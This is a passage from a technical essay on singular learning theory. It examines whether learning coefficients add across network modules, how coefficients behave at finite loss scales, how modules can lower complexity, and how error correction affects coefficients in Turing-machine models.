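In *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues argue that networks made of separate modules tend to have low learning coefficients. Their argument depends on whether free directions in different modules interfere with each other.

For the loss $w_1^2$ in a space with three parameters, $w_2$ and $w_3$ can change independently without raising the loss, so the best parameters fill a plane. For the loss $w_1^2w_2^2$ in a space with two parameters, each parameter can move away from the origin without raising the loss only while the other stays at zero, so the best parameters form a cross. Bushnaq and colleagues count degrees of freedom as the number of parameters minus $2\lambda$. Both losses have $\lambda=1/2$ and two free directions at the origin, but the first has two degrees of freedom and the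 second has one. The count can also be fractional, as with $w_1^2w_2^4$, which has $\lambda=1/4$ and therefore 1.5 degrees of freedom.

A network with two modules that read different inputs and write to different outputs has three groups of parameters: $\theta_1$ inside module 1, $\theta_2$ inside module 2, and the cross-connections between them. We define the loss as the mean squared change in the trained network's outputs, which is $K$ up to a constant. If the cross-connections stay at zero, the loss is $L_1(\theta_1)+L_2(\theta_2)$. No term contains parameters from both modules, so the modules' free directions cannot interfere, and the sum rule applies. If the modules were connected, some of those directions could interfere, which would give the network fewer degrees of freedom and a higher coefficient.

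### When one module reads from another

Suppose that module 2 also reads a few activations $h_1,\dots,h_k$ from inside module 1. A free direction of module 1 may change these activations without changing module 1's own output, and it can then interfere with module 2. Only directions that leave every $h_i$ unchanged are certain not to. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore add a penalty for changing the activations:

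$$L_{1,C}(\theta_1)=L_1(\theta_1)+\sum_{i=1}^k\mathbb{E}\bigl[(h_i(\theta_1)-h_i^*)^2\bigr],$$

where $h_i^*$ is the activation in the trained network. This constrained loss has a learning coefficient at least as high as that of $L_1$. They then add it to the coefficient of $L_2$ to get the coefficient of the whole network, with the cross-connections fixed at their trained values.

They treat this sum as exact, but in general it is only an upper bound. A change in module 2's output has two parts, one from the altered activations and one from the altered $\theta_2$. If module 2 responds smoothly to the activations, the first part is at most a constant times the change in the $h_i$. As for circuits with a shared output, the total loss is then at most a constant times $L_{1,C}+L_2$, so

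$$\lambda\le\lambda(L_{1,C})+\lambda(L_2).$$

The inequality can be strict because module 2 may compensate for changes in module 1, as when the biases of two circuits cancel. If module 2 only adds its own bias to an activation that module 1 can vary freely, the bound is 1 but the coefficient is 1/2.

Bushnaq and colleagues say that modularity lowers the coefficient "all else equal". They acknowledge that the argument could fail if modularity raised the coefficient in some other way, or if real networks had no modular solutions with low loss. The argument also holds the cross-connections fixed, so it doesn't account for what they add to the coefficient. This contribution can be large. In the linear network with two separate tasks, cross-connections that the data constrained to zero accounted for 9 of the total coefficient of 18.

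### A coupling too weak for the data to detect

The constrained loss treats every connection alike, however weak it is. To see what this misses, let module 1 have parameters $a$ and $u$, and let module 2 have parameters $b$ and $v$. The parameters $a$ and $b$ affect their own module's output. The parameter $u$ only sets an activation that module 2 reads through a fixed connection of strength $\eta$, and module 2 multiplies what it receives by $v$. If all four parameters are zero in the trained network,

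$$K=a^2+b^2+\eta^2u^2v^2 .$$

Each of $u$ and $v$ is free within its own module. At $\eta=0$ both are also free in the whole network, so $\lambda=1$ and $m=1$. For any nonzero $\eta$, the coupling term contributes $(\lambda,m)=(1/2,2)$, and the sum rule gives $\lambda=3/2$ and $m=2$ for the whole network. The learning coefficient is therefore the same for a connection of strength $10^{-30}$ as for one of strength 1.

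A learner with a finite sample would hardly treat these two connections alike. Leaving out the random fluctuation of the sample, the part of the marginal likelihood that involves $u$ and $v$ is the average of

$$e^{-n\eta^2u^2v^2}$$

over the prior. This depends on $n$ and $\eta$ only through $n\eta^2$, so a coupling of strength $\eta$ with $n$ observations has the same effect as one of strength 1 with $n\eta^2$ observations. With $\eta=10^{-3}$, a million observations tell the learner as much about $u$ and $v$ as a single observation would at full strength. With $\eta=10^{-30}$, that takes $10^{60}$ observations.

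The strength of a coupling also depends on how far the parameters can move. These figures are for $u$ and $v$ between $-1$ and $1$. If each could reach 10, the product $u^2v^2$ could reach 10,000, and a coupling with $\eta=10^{-3}$ would begin to matter after about a hundred observations.

### The coefficient at a loss scale

Instead of taking the limit as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero, Bushnaq and colleagues propose using the slope of the volume $V(\varepsilon)$ at a finite $\varepsilon$:

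$$\lambda(\varepsilon)=\frac{d\log V(\varepsilon)}{d\log\varepsilon}.$$

For a learner with $n$ observations, the relevant scale is about $1/n$. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) points out that in a regular model this corresponds to a grid of parameters with spacing of order $1/\sqrt n$.

Bushnaq and colleagues illustrate the definition with a single parameter and the loss

$$L(w)=c^2w^2+w^4,$$

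where $c$ is much smaller than 1. The two terms are equal at $|w|=c$, where each is $c^4$, so the behavior changes when $\varepsilon$ is near $c^4$.

- If $\varepsilon$ is much larger than $c^4$, the quartic term dominates at the edge of the region. The condition $L<\varepsilon$ means roughly $|w|<\varepsilon^{1/4}$, so $V\approx2\varepsilon^{1/4}$ and $\lambda(\varepsilon)\approx1/4$.
- If $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $c^4$, the quadratic term dominates. The condition becomes $|w|<\varepsilon^{1/2}/c$, so $V\approx2\varepsilon^{1/2}/c$ and $\lambda(\varepsilon)\approx1/2$.

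Solving the quadratic equation for $w^2$ gives the whole curve:

$$\lambda(\varepsilon)=\frac14\left(1+\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+4\varepsilon/c^4}}\right).$$

At $\varepsilon=2c^4$, for example, the value is 1/3. With $c=0.1$, the change happens around $\varepsilon=10^{-4}$, which corresponds to about ten thousand observations. With $c=0.01$, the change takes about a hundred million observations. Until then, the parameter has the complexity of a purely quartic parameter, although its learning coefficient is 1/2.

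The coupled modules also have an exact formula. For given $u$ and $v$, the pair $(a,b)$ has to lie in a disc of area $\pi(\varepsilon-\eta^2u^2v^2)$. Averaging this area over $u$ and $v$, with zero wherever the bracket is negative, and taking the slope gives

$$\lambda(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{1-\eta^2/(9\varepsilon)}\quad(\varepsilon\ge\eta^2),\qquad \lambda(\varepsilon)=\frac32-\frac{3}{8+3\log(\eta^2/\varepsilon)}\quad(\varepsilon\le\eta^2).$$

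The table shows the result for $\eta=10^{-3}$. The third column is the free energy that the coupling adds, and the last is the estimate $\tfrac12\log n-\log\log n$, which uses only the limiting pair.

| Observations | $\lambda(1/n)$ | Added free energy (nats) | Estimate from the limit (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^4$ | 1.001 | 0.001 | 2.4 |
| $10^6$ | 1.125 | 0.10 | 4.3 |
| $10^8$ | 1.36 | 1.2 | 6.3 |
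| $10^{10}$ | 1.42 | 3.0 | 8.4 |
| $10^{12}$ | 1.44 | 5.0 | 10.5 |

At a million observations, the coupling changes the posterior odds by about 10 percent, while the asymptotic estimate is a factor of about 70. The theorem still holds, because the difference between the last two columns approaches a constant of about 6 nats, which is part of the bounded term. That constant grows like $\log(1/\eta)$, so for a weak coupling the bounded term can cancel almost all of the complexity term at any practical sample size.

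A finite sample can also make the coefficient look smaller than its limit. The two one-weight circuits that share an output have $K=\tfrac12(a^2+2\rho ab+b^2)$. Their coefficients add up to 1 in the limit even at $\rho=0.999$, but in a small sample, moving the weights in opposite directions looks the same as moving along a free direction.

Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, give a formula that covers this case. If $K=\tfrac12u^\top Fu$ and the prior on the displacement $u$ is Gaussian with standard deviation $r$, the finite-scale estimate is

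$$q=\frac12\sum_i\frac{nr^2\mu_i}{1+nr^2\mu_i},$$

where the $\mu_i$ are the eigenvalues of $F$, the curvatures of $K$ in its principal directions. A direction counts for almost 1/2 if its curvature is well above $1/(nr^2)$ and for almost nothing if it is well below. (They write the formula for a general inverse temperature, which takes the value $n$ here.) The two correlated weights have curvatures of 1.999 and 0.001. With $r=1$, the estimate is 0.54 at a hundred observations, 0.75 at a thousand and 0.995 at a hundred thousand. At a hundred observations, the pair is therefore only about as complex as a single circuit.

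### Connections of different strengths

Bushnaq and colleagues use the loss scale to estimate how much a connection interferes with the free directions on either side of it. Suppose that module 2 reads an activation $h$ of module 1 through a connection of weight $w$. Changing $h$ then changes the output by an amount proportional to $w$, so the penalty in the constrained loss becomes $w^2$ times the squared change in $h$. If the connection would remove $\tilde\gamma$ degrees of freedom at $w=1$, they estimate that it removes

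$$\gamma=\left(1-\frac{2\log w}{\log\varepsilon}\right)\tilde\gamma$$

for weights between $\varepsilon^{1/2}$ and 1, and none for smaller weights.

At $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$, a weight of 0.1 has two thirds of the full effect, a weight of 0.01 has one third, and a weight of 0.001 has none. Two independent connections of weight 0.01 therefore remove as many degrees of freedom as one of weight 0.1. For weights $w$ above $\varepsilon^{1/2}$, each connection's effect is proportional to $\log(w/\varepsilon^{1/2})$, and the effects of independent connections add.

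This formula does not describe the slope $\lambda(\varepsilon)$. Consider a single parameter $h$ between $-1$ and $1$ with the penalty $w^2h^2$. The share of its range with penalty below $\varepsilon$ is $\varepsilon^{1/2}/w$ when $\varepsilon<w^2$, and 1 otherwise. The slope therefore jumps from 0 to 1/2 at $\varepsilon=w^2$ and then stays there. The gradual factor comes from the ratio

$$\frac{\log V(\varepsilon)}{\log\varepsilon}=\frac12\left(1-\frac{2\log w}{\log\varepsilon}\right),$$

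which is the average of the slope over all logarithmic scales from 1 down to $\varepsilon$. Both quantities are useful. The average gives the total complexity cost at a sample size of $n=1/\varepsilon$, and the slope gives the rate at which that cost rises as more data arrive. For $w=0.03$ and a million observations, the total is about half of what it would be at full strength, but from then on it rises just as fast.

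The formula also assumes that the connections impose independent constraints and that each would add the same amount to the learning coefficient at full strength. Bushnaq and colleagues call it a rough approximation. They propose using it to find modules by dividing the network into parts in the way that minimizes the sum of the logarithms of the connection strengths between parts, with each strength measured relative to $\varepsilon^{1/2}$.

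Apollo Research tried its method on trained networks. In a small transformer that had learned modular addition, it grouped features by their Fourier frequencies, although the researchers describe the example as cherry-picked. In two small language models, TinyStories-1M and GPT2-small, they found no modules. This is weak evidence about whether such models are modular, because the method relies on first transforming the activations into coordinates meant to make the interactions sparser, and in the language models those coordinates made little or no difference to sparsity. The modules may be absent, or they may be visible only in other coordinates.

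Weak signals inside a single module have a similar effect. Bushnaq and colleagues consider a direction in a layer's activations that barely varies over the data. If its root mean square is below $\varepsilon^{1/2}$, the weights that multiply it can change by an amount of order 1 without raising the loss noticeably above $\varepsilon$. Each such direction has one weight for every unit in the next layer, so if that layer has 1,000 units, one weak direction lowers $\lambda(\varepsilon)$ by about 500. In the limit $\varepsilon \to 0$, however, each of those weights may contribute its full 1/2.

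### Choosing the scale in a large network

In the examples with two or four parameters, $\lambda(\varepsilon)$ moves from one stable value to another. A large network may have no stable value over the measurable range of scales. Ji and colleagues calculated the curvatures for every attention head and MLP block of Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, on a bracket-matching task, and found no gap between large and small curvatures. As $nr^2$ rose from $10^4$ to $10^6$, the estimated coefficient grew roughly as its 0.6th power, because more directions became steep enough to count. A coefficient for one of these components therefore means little unless it is reported with the scale.

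*learning zero and what slt gets wrong about it* argues more generally that small changes to the problem can destroy an exactly free direction, and that the limiting coefficient is usually a poor guide to learning with realistic amounts of data. The main example is a network with one input, one output and 128 tanh units learning the zero function. Its squared error is a sum over Hermite modes, which are polynomial patterns of increasing degree, and the higher modes contribute very little. With $n$ observations, modes that contribute much less than $1/n$ to $K$ have no effect, and each of the others adds at most about 1/2 to the coefficient. The essay estimates that the measured coefficient grows like $(\log n)^2$ until it reaches its limit, and a sampling experiment agreed with this.

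The essay originally put the limit at 64 and concluded that the network would approach it only with an astronomically large sample. The author later accepted in the comments that 64 was wrong, but maintained that the fundamental problem remained. Kurumadani's bound puts the limit at about 5.7 at most. The 128 input weights cover constraints of size 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 21, which use 121 weights, and the remaining 7 cover 7/23 of the next constraint. Reaching the limit requires about a dozen visible modes instead of 128, so the sample size at which it applies must be much smaller than the original argument implied. The example still shows that exact and approximate free directions can have similar effects on a finite sample.

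The choice of scale also depends on the purpose. If the purpose is to compare two solutions by their posterior probability, the sample size determines the scale. Researchers who want to understand what a network computes may prefer a larger scale. Bushnaq and colleagues regard the choice as an open problem, but suggest that for several networks trained on the same task from different random starting points, the scale could be set to match the variation between them. Differences smaller than that are probably noise.

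### A test for approximate additivity

The effect of any coupling on the free energy has an exact expression, again leaving out the random fluctuation of the sample. Let $w_1$ and $w_2$ be the parameters of the two modules, with trained values $w_1^*$ and $w_2^*$, and define

$$C(w_1,w_2)=K(w_1,w_2)-K(w_1,w_2^*)-K(w_1^*,w_2).$$

This is what remains after subtracting the loss from changing each module alone. Ji and colleagues call its components the mixed terms. If the prior factorizes, the coupling adds

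$$\Delta F=-\log\bigl\langle e^{-nC}\bigr\rangle_0$$

to the free energy. The brackets denote an average over the uncoupled posterior, in which each module varies as if the other stayed at its trained values. If $|C|$ is below $\delta/n$ throughout the region that this posterior occupies, the change in free energy is at most $\delta$ in either direction.

At sample size $n$, the coefficients add approximately if the coupling terms contribute much less than $1/n$ to $K$ over the region that the posterior occupies. To test this, one can sample settings of module 1 with module 2 fixed, and vice versa, then pair the samples at random and calculate $nC$ for each pair.

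In the example with $\eta=10^{-3}$, the average of $u^2v^2$ is 1/9, so the average of $nC$ at a million observations is 0.11. The exact change in free energy, $\Delta F$, is 0.10 nats. In general, the average of $nC$ is an upper bound on $\Delta F$, but it is a poor estimate once it exceeds 1. At a hundred million observations, the average is 11 but the exact change is 1.2 nats, because the posterior moves away from parameter values where $nC$ is large.

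When $C$ can be negative, its average may be misleading. For two correlated weights, $C=\rho ab$, which averages to zero because $a$ and $b$ are equally likely to have the same sign or opposite signs. Its typical size is about $|\rho|/n$, since the posterior confines each weight to a range of about $n^{-1/2}$. The posterior also multiplies $C$ by $n$, which cancels the $1/n$, so the importance of this coupling doesn't depend on the amount of data.

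The region in the criterion can extend far from the trained parameters, because the posterior spreads out along free directions. If a test keeps $u$ and $v$ within 0.1 of zero, then $u^2v^2$ is at most $10^{-4}$, and the coupling appears ten thousand times weaker than its maximum over the full range. The coupling can't be detected from second derivatives at the trained parameters, because the second derivatives of $u^2v^2$ are zero at the origin.

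The threshold of $1/n$ applies to all the couplings in a network together. With $\eta=10^{-3}$ and $n=10^5$ observations, a single coupling of this kind adds 0.011 nats. A thousand such couplings between separate pairs of parameters add 11 nats, which changes the posterior odds by a factor of about 60,000.

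## Whether a module that is used must raise complexity

A module with $v$ parameters adds at most $v/2$ to the learning coefficient of a model that fits equally well without it. The change has no matching lower bound. A module can affect the output at almost every solution and still leave the coefficient unchanged or lower it by a large amount.

### The most a module can add

Suppose the model without the module has parameters $w$ and can represent the truth. A module with parameters $u$ changes the output by $g(x,w,u)$, which is zero when $u=0$. The module may interact with $w$ in any way, unlike a circuit that only adds into a shared output. We require only that the root mean square of $g$ is at most $C|u|$ for some constant $C$. Any smooth module satisfies this when the parameters and inputs are bounded.

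Write $K_0(w)$ for the Kullback–Leibler function of the model without the module. With Gaussian noise of variance 1, the inequality used for circuits with a shared output gives

$$K(w,u)\le 2K_0(w)+C^2|u|^2 .$$

Since $|u|^2$ has coefficient $v/2$, the sum and comparison rules give $\Delta\lambda\le v/2$. If the module changes the output by at most a constant times $|u|^k$, the same argument gives the smaller bound $v/(2k)$.

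Regular models reach the bound exactly, and for independent modules $\Delta\lambda$ is positive whenever the module's parameters affect the predictions.

The bound can fail if the module is necessary. Suppose a model predicts $u\,(w\cdot x)$ with $d$ weights, and the truth is a nonzero linear function. Let the module be the single parameter $u$. Without it, the output is zero whatever the weights are, so $\lambda=0$. With it, the data constrain every direction except the one that rescales $u$ against $w$, so $\lambda=d/2$. Adding one parameter raises $\lambda$ by $d/2$ because the weights have no effect without it.

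### A condition that prevents a fall

For each setting $u$ of the module, let $V_u(\varepsilon)$ be the prior volume of the other parameters $w$ with $K(w,u)<\varepsilon$. If the priors on $w$ and $u$ are independent, the volume for the whole model is the average of $V_u(\varepsilon)$ over $u$. Suppose $V_u(\varepsilon)\le C\,V_0(\varepsilon)$ for every $u$, with some constant $C$. Then the average is also at most $C\,V_0(\varepsilon)$, so the larger model's volume shrinks at least as fast as the smaller model's, and $\Delta\lambda\ge0$.

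A module cannot lower the coefficient unless some of its settings give the other parameters a much larger volume of low-error values than they have when the module is off. Independent modules never do this, because any error one module makes leaves less of the total allowed error for the others.

A module can be used, as judged by ablation, without raising the learning coefficient at all. Adding a second bias to the same output as the first leaves the coefficient at 1/2, because the two biases affect the output only through their sum. But the second bias still counts as used, because it is nonzero at almost every solution and removing it there changes the output.

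### A module that subtracts

The condition fails for a model whose predicted mean is $|w|^2=w_1^2+\dots+w_d^2$ when the true mean is 0. Here $K=\tfrac12|w|^4$, so the set where $K<\varepsilon$ is the ball $|w|<(2\varepsilon)^{1/4}$. Its volume is proportional to $\varepsilon^{d/4}$, so $\lambda=d/4$.

Now add a module with one parameter $t$ that subtracts $t$ from the prediction:

$$K=\tfrac12\bigl(|w|^2-t\bigr)^2 .$$

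Replacing $t$ with $s=t-|w|^2$ preserves volumes and turns this into $\tfrac12s^2$, so $\lambda=1/2$ for every $d$. This agrees with Kurumadani's bound of half the number of directions that are not free, since the data constrain only $s$. The marginal cost is $\tfrac12-\tfrac d4$, which is negative for $d\ge3$.

The solutions are the points with $t=|w|^2$, and $t$ is zero at only one of them, $w=0$. At every other solution, removing the module changes the prediction from 0 to $|w|^2$. By the ablation test, the module is therefore used at almost every solution, although it is not necessary.

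It becomes necessary if the truth is $-1$. Without the module, no prediction can be negative, so the best parameter is $w=0$ and the excess loss is

$$K=\tfrac12\bigl(|w|^2+1\bigr)^2-\tfrac12=|w|^2+\tfrac12|w|^4 .$$

The quadratic term gives $\lambda=d/2$. With the module and a range of $t$ that extends above 1, the coefficient is again 1/2. The module also lowers the loss by half a nat per observation, so both leading terms of the free energy are lower with it.

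| $d$ | $\lambda$ without module, truth 0 | $\lambda$ without module, truth $-1$ | $\lambda$ with module | $\Delta\lambda$, truth 0 | $\Delta\lambda$, truth $-1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | +1/4 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | −1/2 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 3/2 | 1/2 | −1/4 | −1 |
| 10 | 5/2 | 5 | 1/2 | −2 | −9/2 |
| 100 | 25 | 50 | 1/2 | −49/2 | −99/2 |

The effect on the posterior is large. Let $d=10$ and the truth be 0, with $w$ uniform on the unit ball and $t$ uniform on $[-1,1]$. If we ignore the random fluctuation of the sample, the complexity penalty at a million observations is 31.6 nats without the module and 6.7 nats with it, so the odds in favor of the model with the module are about 67 billion to one. Within that model, the posterior probability that $t$ is below 0.1 is about one in 100,000.

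### Why the coefficient falls

When $t=0$, the sum of squares must equal zero, so every $w_i$ must be zero and a single equation fixes all $d$ parameters. When $t$ is positive, the same equation puts $w$ on a sphere of radius $\sqrt t$, which leaves $d-1$ directions free. If the tolerated error in the prediction is $\delta=(2\varepsilon)^{1/2}$, the settings of $w$ within this error fill a small ball with volume proportional to $\delta^{d/2}$ when the module is off ($t=0$), and a thin shell with volume proportional to $\delta$ when it is on ($t>0$). For $d=10$ and $\delta=10^{-3}$, these factors are $10^{-15}$ and $10^{-3}$.

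The module adds a parameter, but it also frees parameters that previously had to stay near zero, and for $d\ge3$ the second effect is larger. This depends on all the squares sharing one output. If each $w_i^2$ has a separate output and the module subtracts $t$ from the first output, the module frees only $w_1$, and the coefficient rises from $d/4$ to $\tfrac12+\tfrac{d-1}{4}$, so $\Delta\lambda=+\tfrac14$.

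The same structure occurs in factor analysis. Take two uncorrelated observed variables, each with variance 1, and a model with $k$ hidden factors and a $2\times k$ weight matrix $W$. If the noise variances are fixed at 1, all $2k$ weights must be zero for the model to match the true distribution. $K$ is then comparable to $|W|^4$, and $\lambda=k/2$.

If the noise variances can vary, they can decrease to offset the variance that the factors add. $K$ is then comparable to $s_1^2+s_2^2+(w_1\cdot w_2)^2$, where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the errors in the two total variances. For $k\ge2$ each term contributes 1/2, so $\lambda=3/2$. With ten factors, letting the noise variances vary adds two parameters but lowers the coefficient from 5 to 1.5.

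A module can also free parameters by switching off whatever they feed into. Suppose a model predicts $w\cdot x$ with $d\ge2$ weights when the truth is 0. All the weights have to be near zero, so $\lambda=d/2$. Add a muting module that multiplies the prediction by $1-u$, which has no effect at $u=0$. Then $K$ is comparable to $(1-u)^2|w|^2$. By the product rule, $\lambda$ falls to the smaller of $1/2$ and $d/2$, which is $1/2$.

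At most solutions, $u=1$ and the weights are arbitrary. Removing the module there restores the output $w\cdot x$, so the module counts as used under an ablation test. With 100 weights, adding the module lowers the learning coefficient from 50 to 1/2.

### What complex numbers would forbid

The fall in the subtracting example cannot happen for complex thresholds. Mustaţă (2011), in *IMPANGA lecture notes on log canonical thresholds*, states the theorem that rules it out, called inversion of adjunction. Restricting a function to a smooth hypersurface never raises its complex threshold at a point of that hypersurface. Turning the module off restricts the function to the hyperplane $t=0$. If real thresholds obeyed the theorem, the model with the module could not have a lower coefficient than the model without it near a solution where the module is off.

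Let $Q=w_1^2+\dots+w_d^2$. Mustaţă's formula for homogeneous polynomials with an isolated singularity gives $Q$ a complex threshold of $\min(1,d/2)$. The function $Q-t$ has no singularity, so its threshold is 1. In each case $K$ is half the square of the function, so its threshold is half as large.

| $d$ | Real threshold of $K$ without module | Real threshold with module | Complex threshold without module | Complex threshold with module |
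|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 10 | 5/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Complex squares can cancel, so the equation $Q=0$ has complex solutions far from the origin when $d\ge2$. A single equation removes only one complex dimension, so the module has nothing to free.

Saito (2007) points out in *On real log canonical thresholds* that the real threshold of a single function can exceed 1, the upper bound for the complex threshold, if the real zero set has codimension greater than 1. For $Q$ the codimension is $d$.

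Jaudon notes that real thresholds in general lack both inversion of adjunction and semicontinuity. Semicontinuity roughly means that a small change to a function cannot lower its threshold. In the example, changing $t$ from 0 to a small positive number lowers the real threshold of $K$, viewed as a function of $w$, from $d/4$ to $1/2$.

The complex theorem still gives a partial guarantee for real models. If $K_0$ is comparable to a sum of squared errors $f_1^2+\dots+f_r^2$, then the ideal generated by these errors has real threshold $2\lambda_0$, where $\lambda_0$ is the coefficient of the model without the module. After singularities are resolved, a threshold is a minimum over the components of the resolved zero set. The real threshold includes only components with real points, so it is never smaller than the complex one.

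Combining this with inversion of adjunction, which also holds for ideals, gives a chain of inequalities near a solution where the module is off:

$$2\lambda\;\ge\;\text{complex threshold with the module}\;\ge\;\text{complex threshold without it}.$$

If the last quantity equals $2\lambda_0$, the module cannot lower the local coefficient there. The two are equal when the errors are monomials, because the formula Lin proves for the real threshold of a monomial ideal matches the one Mustaţă gives for the complex threshold. So no module can lower the local coefficient of $u^2v^2$ or $w^4$ at a point where the module is off.

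The guarantee is only local. In the muting example, the errors are the monomials $w_1,\dots,w_d$. The local coefficient at $w=0$, $u=0$ is still $d/2$ after we add the module, as guaranteed. The solutions with coefficient 1/2 are far away, at $u=1$.

### Error correction

Error correction can also reduce the complexity added by parameters that a model relies on. The clearest results come from Bayesian inference over computer programs. A Turing machine is an idealized computer that follows a finite table of rules, and a universal Turing machine can run any other machine from a written copy of its table. Murfet and Troiani (2025), in *Programs as Singularities*, turn these tables into a statistical model by letting the universal machine misread them. For each table entry and each possible wrong value, a parameter gives the probability that the machine reads that value. An ordinary program is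 the point where all these probabilities are zero.

Their $K$ is comparable to the average over inputs of the squared probability that the final state is wrong:

$$K\sim\mathbb{E}_x\bigl[\Pr(\text{wrong final state}\mid x,w)^2\bigr].$$

Moving all output probabilities slightly away from 0 and 1 makes this comparison valid. The universal machine draws an independent error each time it reads an entry, so the same entry can be right at one step and wrong at the next.

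Consider a single error rate $w$, with all the others at zero. If the program gives the right answer despite any $s$ misreadings of the entry, a wrong answer takes at least $s+1$ of them. Its probability is then at most a constant times $w^{s+1}$, and $K$ is at most a constant times $w^{2(s+1)}$. The parameter's coefficient is therefore at most

$$\frac{1}{2(s+1)}.$$

This is 1/2 without protection and 1/4 with protection against one error. Using only the fact that $K$ has no terms of order $s+1$ or lower gives the weaker bound $1/(s+2)$.

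Murfet and Troiani prove the sharper bound for many parameters at once. They choose a set $J$ of $d_J$ possible errors and hold all other error rates at zero. If the program can correct any combination of up to $C$ errors from this set, its local coefficient in the restricted model satisfies

$$\lambda_J\le\frac{d_J}{2(C+1)} .$$

The reason is the same. The probability of more than $C$ errors is at most a constant times $|w|^{C+1}$, and the volume of the region where $|w|^{2(C+1)}<\varepsilon$ is proportional to $\varepsilon^{d_J/(2(C+1))}$.

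Protection has to cover every use of an entry. Murfet and Troiani analyze a machine that decides whether a string contains the letter A. They run it for two steps on six short inputs and consider one possible error, in which the machine stays in its "reject" state after reading an A. The entry affects the result through eight paths. A single error on any of seven is harmless on all six inputs, but an error on the eighth gives the wrong answer on the input BA. That one failure is enough to make $K$ approximately proportional to $w^2$, so the entry still has coefficient 1/2.

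### One copy or three

Redundancy lowers the coefficient only if the copies share their parameters. Suppose a program's answer depends on one entry, and a majority vote among three readings decides the result. Assume for now that the vote itself never fails.

| Design | Probability of a wrong answer | $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|
| One copy, read once | $w$ | 1/2 |
| Three copies with separate error rates | about $w_1w_2+w_1w_3+w_2w_3$ | 3/4 |
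| One copy, read three times | about $3w^2$ | 1/4 |

With three separate copies, $K$ is comparable to $w_1^2w_2^2+w_1^2w_3^2+w_2^2w_3^2$, the same function as in the latent tree example, so the coefficient is again 3/4. Each copy contributes 1/4, half as much as an unprotected copy. With a majority vote among $2s+1$ separate copies, the coefficient is $(2s+1)/(2s+2)$, which approaches 1 as $s$ grows. If the vote instead reads one copy $2s+1$ times, the coefficient is $1/(2s+2)$, which approaches 0.

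The value 3/4 depends on error rates being non-negative. If the three parameters could also be negative, the products could cancel and the coefficient would be 1/2. This illustrates Lin's inequality that restricting a region at a boundary point can raise the threshold there but not lower it.

The shared design has lower complexity because the vote allows much larger error rates. With a million observations, a wrong-answer probability of up to about 0.001 is compatible with the data. Without the vote, $w$ has to stay below that value, but with it $w$ can be as large as 0.018, since $3w^2$ is then about 0.001.

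This also makes it harder to tell by ablation whether the voter is used. At the exact program, where $w=0$, all three readings agree, so replacing the vote with one reading changes nothing. At $w=0.018$, the same replacement raises the probability of a wrong answer from about 0.001 to 0.018. The voter is therefore used at typical parameters under the posterior, but an ablation test on the exact program would not detect this.

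### When a voter pays for itself

A voter has parameters of its own, and errors in them can spoil the answer. Let $w$ be $d$ shared error rates that the vote protects against single errors, and let $u$ be $v$ error rates in the voter, with no protection. A wrong answer requires at least one error in the voter or two in the shared part, so its probability is at most a constant times $|u|+|w|^2$. $K$ is then at most a constant times $|u|^2+|w|^4$, and the sum rule gives

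$$\lambda\le\frac v2+\frac d4 .$$

Without the voter, suppose that each of the $d$ errors can spoil the answer by itself on some input. Since error rates cannot be negative, the effects of different errors cannot cancel, and the coefficient is exactly $d/2$. The voter therefore lowers the coefficient if

$$v<\frac d2 .$$

For $d=100$ and $v=20$, the coefficient falls from 50 to at most 35, which reduces the leading term by at least 207 nats at a million observations. If the vote corrects any $C$ errors in the shared part, the condition becomes $v<\tfrac{C}{C+1}d$. By this calculation, a voter with as many parameters as the part it protects is not guaranteed to lower the coefficient, however many errors it corrects.

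The break-even point rests on several assumptions:

- Each use of a shared parameter draws a new error.
- One error in the shared part spoils at most one of the three runs, and the voter then gives the right answer.
- The voter's parameters cost nothing in the program without a voter.

The first assumption makes the result very hard to apply to neural networks. A weight with the wrong value is wrong every time the network uses it, so voting among three uses of the same weight cannot correct the error. Copies with separate weights can fail separately, but the table shows that, in this error model, three separate copies have higher complexity than one. Murfet and Troiani describe their way of modeling noisy execution as unusual.

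### Whether real programs gain from it

It is still unknown whether adding error correction lowers the coefficient in actual Turing machines. One obstacle is that if the machine writes the wrong final state in the last step, no later step can correct it. No program can therefore correct every possible single error, so Murfet and Troiani restrict their theorem to a chosen set of errors and make no claim about the coefficient in the full parameter space. They add that majority voting may help if the correction mechanism is protected, and that allowing errors in the mechanism is a further problem.

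A count of the possible errors gives a way to test particular programs. Let $a$ be the number of errors that can spoil the answer on their own, and let $b$ be the number that can do so only in combination with others. The reasoning used for the voter gives

$$\frac a2\;\le\;\lambda\;\le\;\frac a2+\frac b4 .$$

Error correction certainly lowers the coefficient if the upper bound for the corrected program is below the lower bound for the original. Both programs must solve the same problem with the same symbols and states. The corrected program then adds no parameters to the model, but it uses table entries that the original does not.

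A low learning coefficient is not in itself evidence of error correction. The machine that looks for an A has 30 possible errors, and Murfet and Troiani show that at most six of them can spoil the answer on their own in two steps. The other 24 contribute at most 6 to the coefficient and the six at most 3, so $\lambda\le9$, compared with 15 for a regular model with 30 parameters. But the machine has no error-correcting mechanism. Many of the 24 errors are harmless because they are in entries that the machine doesn't reach on these inputs, or because they change a symbol that no longer matters.

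Error correction may lower the complexity of long programs. A program that runs a computation three times and votes on the answers needs a voter and code to restart the computation. If the size of this extra code stays roughly constant as the computation's own table grows, $v$ will eventually be less than $d/2$. But it is difficult to confine an error to one run. A single misreading could overwrite a stored answer or send the machine to the wrong part of the tape, and all three votes could then be wrong.

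## What measured learning coefficients show

Exact learning coefficients are known for only a few kinds of model, so researchers estimate them by sampling for other trained networks. The estimates agree fairly well with the exact values for linear networks. But the increase from adding a module is calculated as the difference between two estimates, and it can easily be smaller than their errors. No published study appears to have measured the coefficients of two modules separately and then together, so existing experiments provide only indirect evidence about additivity.

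### How the estimator works

Lau and colleagues start from the trained weights $w^*$ and sample other weights near them from the density

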